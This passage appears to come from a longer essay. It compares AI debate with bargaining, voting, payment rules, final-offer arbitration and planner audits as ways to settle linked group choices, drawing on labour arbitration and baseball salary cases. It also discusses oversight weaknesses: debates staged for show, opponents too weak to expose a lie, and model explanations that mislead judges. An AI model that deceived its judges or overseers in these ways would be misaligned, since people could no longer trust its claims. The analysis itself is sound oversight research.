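A manager can audit reports, for example by comparing what each store requested with what it later sold. Departments that compete for the same money also have a reason to expose one another's inflated requests. In markets, the closest equivalent to a debate opponent is a trader who spots a false price and can profit by correcting it. This works only if a later outcome settles the bet, and an option the board rejects has no outcome. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments deter a group from lying on its own without needing an opponent, but they reward nobody for exposing collusion.

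Opponents can also help while a procedure is still being designed. An and Du describe auction rules that developers train against a program that searches for profitable lies, penalising each rule by the amount a liar would gain. If the search is weak, lying can appear unprofitable in training even though a stronger search would find lies that pay off. Debate has the same problem when the opponent is too weak to find the flaw in an argument.

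### Tests

Researchers could compare the procedures by assigning the values themselves, so that they know every true value, which nobody would in a real hospital. Volunteers would earn money according to the hospital table, and each would see only their own group's column. AI agents that were free to lie would represent the groups in bargaining, mediation, package votes, a payment rule, reports to a planner, and a debate before a judge who wanted the highest total. The researchers would measure how far each result fell below the one that honest reports produce. In some runs, one group would get a weaker agent, to show how much the group loses and whether it notices.

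Researchers should run the debates both with and without records that an opponent could cite against a false claim. If debate does better than the other procedures only when it has records, the researchers should give the same records to the bargainers and the planner. If those procedures then improve just as much, the protection against false claims comes from the records rather than from having an opponent.

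A similar experiment could test feedback training by assigning preferences to raters and paying them according to how the trained model behaves. Ordinary training would lose some welfare because raters lie, while the median rule would lose some even if every rater were honest. If the loss from lying is smaller, developers would do better to use ordinary training and tolerate some lying.

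## Using debate inside another procedure

Even if argument before a judge cannot settle a linked choice, it might settle some of the questions inside it. For example, an opponent can expose a false claim about the Cézanne without deciding which museum should have it. Labour arbitration, in which an employer and a union ask a neutral person to rule on their disputes, already uses argument in this limited way.

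### Reducing a linked problem to one issue

An arbitrator could not sensibly decide all of a factory's promotions. Promoting a welder to foreman leaves a welding job vacant, and whoever fills it leaves another vacancy. But if the contract requires the company to advertise each vacancy and give it to the longest-serving applicant who can do the work, an arbitrator can decide whether a particular applicant can do it, because the employer and the union have already agreed on the rest of the procedure.

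In *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator*, Fuller discusses a union's claim that General Electric had put four men in a lower pay grade than their work deserved. A district judge refused to send the claim to arbitration, reasoning that the arbitrator would be creating a new job classification. Fuller replied that the company and the union had already created the grades, so the arbitrator only had to decide which one fitted the men's work. An appeals court also refused, reasoning that the contract identified the grades only by number and so left nothing to interpret. Fuller thought a number could acquire a meaning through practice, just as a job title can.

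Fuller contrasts such disputes with a plan to correct a factory's whole wage structure. The company and the union agree that some jobs pay too little compared with others, and set aside enough money for a general rise of five cents an hour. A larger raise for one job then leaves less money for the others. If the parties agree on some wages but not on the whole plan, those partial agreements lapse, and the arbitrator usually has to start again. Fuller thought this was even harder than dividing the Timken paintings. The museums could correct a judge's worst mistakes by trading afterwards, but employers and unions rarely change an arbitrator's award.

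### Hearings that are not really hearings

Such cases can go to a tripartite board, on which a neutral chair sits with one arbitrator chosen by each side. The side members can warn the chair how changing one wage would upset others, but they cannot act fully as either advocates or judges. If the award needs a majority, the chair must also bargain for one of their votes, so the board continues the negotiation in what Fuller called "an inept and distorted form". He preferred a single arbitrator who must discuss the draft award with one named adviser from each side but may ignore their advice. He would have used even this arrangement only when a case clearly needed it.

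Fuller worried more broadly about procedures that only imitate a hearing. In the worst case, the two sides' representatives have already agreed on the result, but witnesses testify and lawyers argue so that the workers will accept it as a neutral ruling. He also warned arbitrators against mediating cases they must also decide. In a dismissal dispute, for example, an arbitrator who explores a settlement may learn that some people in the union think the worker is innocent but a troublemaker they would like to be rid of. The arbitrator will find this hard to ignore when writing the award.

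AI debate could go wrong in the same ways. A company whose planner has already made a choice could stage a debate about it for show. A model that has mediated between the museums has information about what each would accept, so it should not judge their dispute. The second problem is easier to solve with software than with people, because the museums can have a copy of the model that had no access to the confidential talks judge instead.

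### Choosing between final offers

In ordinary arbitration, both sides have a reason to take extreme positions because they expect the arbitrator to compromise. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) credits Stevens with proposing final-offer arbitration as a remedy in 1966. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. Fuller had already described a chairman who tried something similar. The chairman wrote down a fair wage and asked the two side members for their own figures, the closer of which would become the award, but both members resigned.

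Suppose a union and an employer both expect the arbitrator's idea of a fair daily wage to be around $100, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10. If the arbitrator split the difference between their offers, the union could gain $10 by raising its demand from $110 to $130. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator instead picks whichever offer is closer to the wage they consider fair. The table shows how the union does if the employer offers $87.50.

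| Union's demand | Chance that the union wins | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | 65% | $98.80 |
| $112.50 | 50% | $100 |
| $130 | 19% | $95.60 |

In this model, each side's best offer is about 1.25 standard deviations from the expected fair wage. The offers therefore stay $25 apart, and the gap would widen if the arbitrator were harder to predict.

When a dispute covers several issues, the arbitrator can either rule on each separately or choose one whole package. If the choices are linked, choosing a whole package prevents a combination that neither side offered. For example, if group 1 offers A only (the ward) and group 2 offers B only (the clinic), an arbitrator who rules on each facility separately could take the ward from one offer and the clinic from the other, and the hospital would open both.

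Stevens feared, however, that whole-package arbitration could force a choice between two unworkable offers. Powers disagrees and calculates that arbitrating the whole package makes offers more moderate. With two issues like the wage above and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the best offers are about $10.90 from the expected figure on each issue, compared with $12.50 when the arbitrator rules on them separately. But his model assumes that the values of the two issues add up, so it doesn't cover the linked issues that worried Stevens. If the hospital's arbitrator received only "both" and "neither", the better offer would be worth 10 points, although "A only" is worth 21.

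### Evidence from baseball and public pay

Major League Baseball uses final-offer arbitration for salaries. About 150 players agreed terms with their clubs on deadline day in January 2026, and only 18 exchanged figures (*3 takeaways from arbitration deadline*, 2026). The pitcher Tarik Skubal asked for $32 million and the Detroit Tigers offered $19 million, so they argued over whether he was worth more or less than the midpoint, $25.5 million. The panel chose his figure a day after the hearing (Click2Houston, *Tarik Skubal wins salary arbitration case, will be paid record $32 million*, 2026). Players won eight of that year's 12 hearings, but clubs have won 362 to the players' 278 since 1974 (Associated Press, *Marlins win arbitration hearing vs pitcher Calvin Faucher*, 2026).

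The large number of settlements fits the theory that both sides fear losing everything they asked for. *File and Trial* similarly concludes that players and clubs are averse to the risk of a hearing. But the figures don't show how many would have settled under ordinary arbitration. Marburger (2004), in *Arbitrator Compromise in Final Offer Arbitration*, found evidence that baseball arbitrators' own idea of a fair salary is a compromise between the two sides' views, so exaggeration may still help a side a little. It is also unclear whether offers stay as far apart as the theory predicts, since *Convergence or Divergence in Final-Offer Arbitration in Professional Baseball* disputes that prediction for settings where people have motives other than money.

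Public pay disputes provide better evidence about advocates. Ashenfelter and Dahl's *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* studies final-offer arbitration for New Jersey's police officers and firefighters from 1978 to 1995. Employers won 41% of cases when neither side hired an expert (usually a lawyer) and 45% when both did. They won 71% when only the employer hired one and 19% when only the union did. Each side therefore had a reason to hire an expert, although the experts' effects cancelled out when both sides did. Both sides hired one in 31% of cases in 1978 and in 82% by the end of the period. The gap between the two sides' offers also narrowed.

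### Two debaters with rival packages

Having two AI debaters defend complete packages before a judge closely resembles final-offer arbitration, since the judge must pick one package unchanged. The New Jersey results suggest that the debaters should be equally capable, which is easy to arrange if both are copies of one model.

A union has to live with the award, whereas an AI debater loses only the verdict. Debaters trained on thousands of verdicts may also know the judge far better than a union knows its arbitrator. Powers cites a 1979 result by Crawford that if both sides know exactly what the arbitrator considers fair, final-offer arbitration produces the same outcome as ordinary arbitration. Debaters who knew the judge that well might both propose the judge's favourite package, and the judge's own weights would then decide the outcome.

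The groups could prevent this by writing the packages themselves and leaving only the argument to the debaters. The pressure to settle might still be weak. A player and a club can agree on any salary between their figures, but the hospital has no package halfway between the ward and the clinic. If the judge is equally likely to choose either, groups 1 and 2 would each average 8 points, and no package gives both that much. They would probably go to the judge unless they could pay each other or trade over some other decision.

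### Settling facts within a negotiation

Debate could also play a smaller part inside another procedure. This and the next three combinations are proposals that no one seems to have tested in full on a linked choice, though some experiments cover parts of them.

The museums' agents could bargain over how to divide all the paintings until one agent relies on a claim that the other doubts, such as that the Cézanne needs $2 million of restoration. They would write down the claim and pause the talks while two debaters argued about it before a conservator. Both museums would accept the conservator's finding for the rest of the negotiation, and the agents would resume bargaining, free to change who gets any of the paintings.

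In Ali's experiment, more deals helped everyone once the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, which suggests that better information can help bargainers. The voters never saw this information, but they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and blocked the other 83. They could already recognise a bad offer, so the information helped by leading the proposer to make better ones. However, the experiment supplied correct figures, so it did not test whether debate could establish them.

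One weakness of this approach is that a claim that looks like a separate question of fact may depend on the rest of the bargain. For example, whether the Gallery would show the Cézanne to more visitors depends on which other paintings it gets. Fuller noticed a similar problem in labour disputes, where the evidence on whether an arbitrator may hear a case is usually the same as the evidence on who should win it. He thought arbitrators should hear that evidence before ruling on either question. A judge in a debate could likewise hear the arguments and then return the claim to the bargainers if it can't be settled separately. The museums would also need to limit challenges so that neither side could cause delay by disputing claim after claim.

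### Applying agreed principles to a case

People could instead bargain or vote over principles and let debaters argue about how to apply them. Suppose the clinic opens, and the three groups vote to admit anyone whose illness has lasted two years and prevents regular work. Two debaters argue about whether a patient with frequent migraines qualifies, and a judge rules and gives reasons. If the groups dislike a series of rulings, they can vote to change the rule. A public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec could supply the principles for disputes about how a model should behave. The debate system that scores arguments against an ethical system chosen in advance partly follows this approach, although nobody voted on that choice.

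The principle has to be specific enough to narrow the question for the debaters. If the groups agree only that the greatest need comes first, the debaters will again have to argue about how to weigh needs. If the clinic has just 50 places, each admission affects other patients, so the rule must also settle the order of the queue.

Very detailed rules cause trouble too. Fuller gave the example of a ban on keeping alcohol in a locker, which becomes hard to apply when a worker explains that a doctor told him to buy a bottle for his sick grandmother. He thought most arbitrators would rather judge dismissals by "just cause" than by a long table of offences. He also noted that when arbitrators set new wages, the available standards all tend to restore an earlier balance. A group that did badly under that balance would gain little even from a debate that applied such a standard correctly.

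### Auditing a planner's plan

An AI planner could publish its complete schedule for the operating theatres and the requirements it claims to meet. A second AI would look for an unmet requirement or a better schedule, and the planner would answer the objection. The hospital's director would then rule on the objection. Recursive debate could narrow a long objection to a single entry in the schedule. If the objection succeeded, the planner would produce a new schedule.

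Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a similar audit in which a person questions one model, with no opponent. If a schedule has *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a problem. If the schedule breaks 20 of 200 requirements, checking 27 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a problem. If it breaks only one, the director has to check 190 to get the same chance. If an opponent finds the broken requirement and points it out, the director needs only one check. Random checks are still worth doing, because they don't depend on the opponent's skill or honesty.

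More checks also give the director more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. With 27 checks, a director who does each one correctly 99% of the time and rejects a schedule after any apparent failure will reject about 24% of flawless schedules. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, language models played both roles, so the results don't show how reliably people would check. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

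An audit can also approve a plan that serves the wrong objective. The opponent might point out that the schedule postpones every hip replacement, but the director could not call this a mistake if the board had asked for as many operations as possible. The director would have to ask the board whether that was the right objective.

Another danger of outside judges, Fuller warned, is that an umpire who resolves every dispute between the same parties for years can become "a kind of super-manager", while the parties lose the ability to govern themselves. A judge who kept ordering small changes to the schedule could end up managing the hospital without ever considering the schedule as a whole.

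### Informing voters and traders

Before a vote on complete packages, one AI debater could defend each package and another could attack it. Voters would question the debaters and then apply their own weights, and no judge would declare a winner. The debaters could also inform traders who bet on each package's effects, and the board could use the resulting prices as forecasts. In the experiments on COVID-19 and little-known scientific developments, debate helped people judge facts more accurately. But the participants judged individual claims and did not vote on packages.

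As Fuller observed, however, voters don't have to listen, even if a broadcasting rule gives both sides equal time. The hospital could pay a random sample of patients to attend the debates and vote on everyone's behalf, if the other patients accepted this. A misleading argument could also persuade the whole electorate if everyone hears the same debate. Organisers could reduce this risk by running several debates with different models and assigning voters to them at random.

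A debate that makes evidence public might give traders in a market less reason to look for it, because they profit from knowing what others don't.

### Why somebody still has to check

If the Gallery accepts a deal because its AI agent wrongly said that the Bellows was undamaged, its consent shows only that it believed the agent. A mediator may repeat the mistake to both museums, a majority of voters may believe it, and a planner may base the whole division on it. A market could penalise the false claim, but only after someone competent examined the painting and settled the bets. Curators who know less than the agent cannot use any of these procedures alone to find out whether the claim is true.

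Asking the agent to explain itself is not enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and that explanations designed to sound plausible can mislead people. They also summarise earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate when questioning a single model than when judging a debate, if the single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

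This is an argument for checking claims, and debate is only one way to check them. Software can verify a formal proof, a conservator can examine a painting, and the director can count a surgeon's hours. Debate adds little where such a test is easy to run. It is most useful when there is too much evidence for a person to read and an opponent can find the part that matters.
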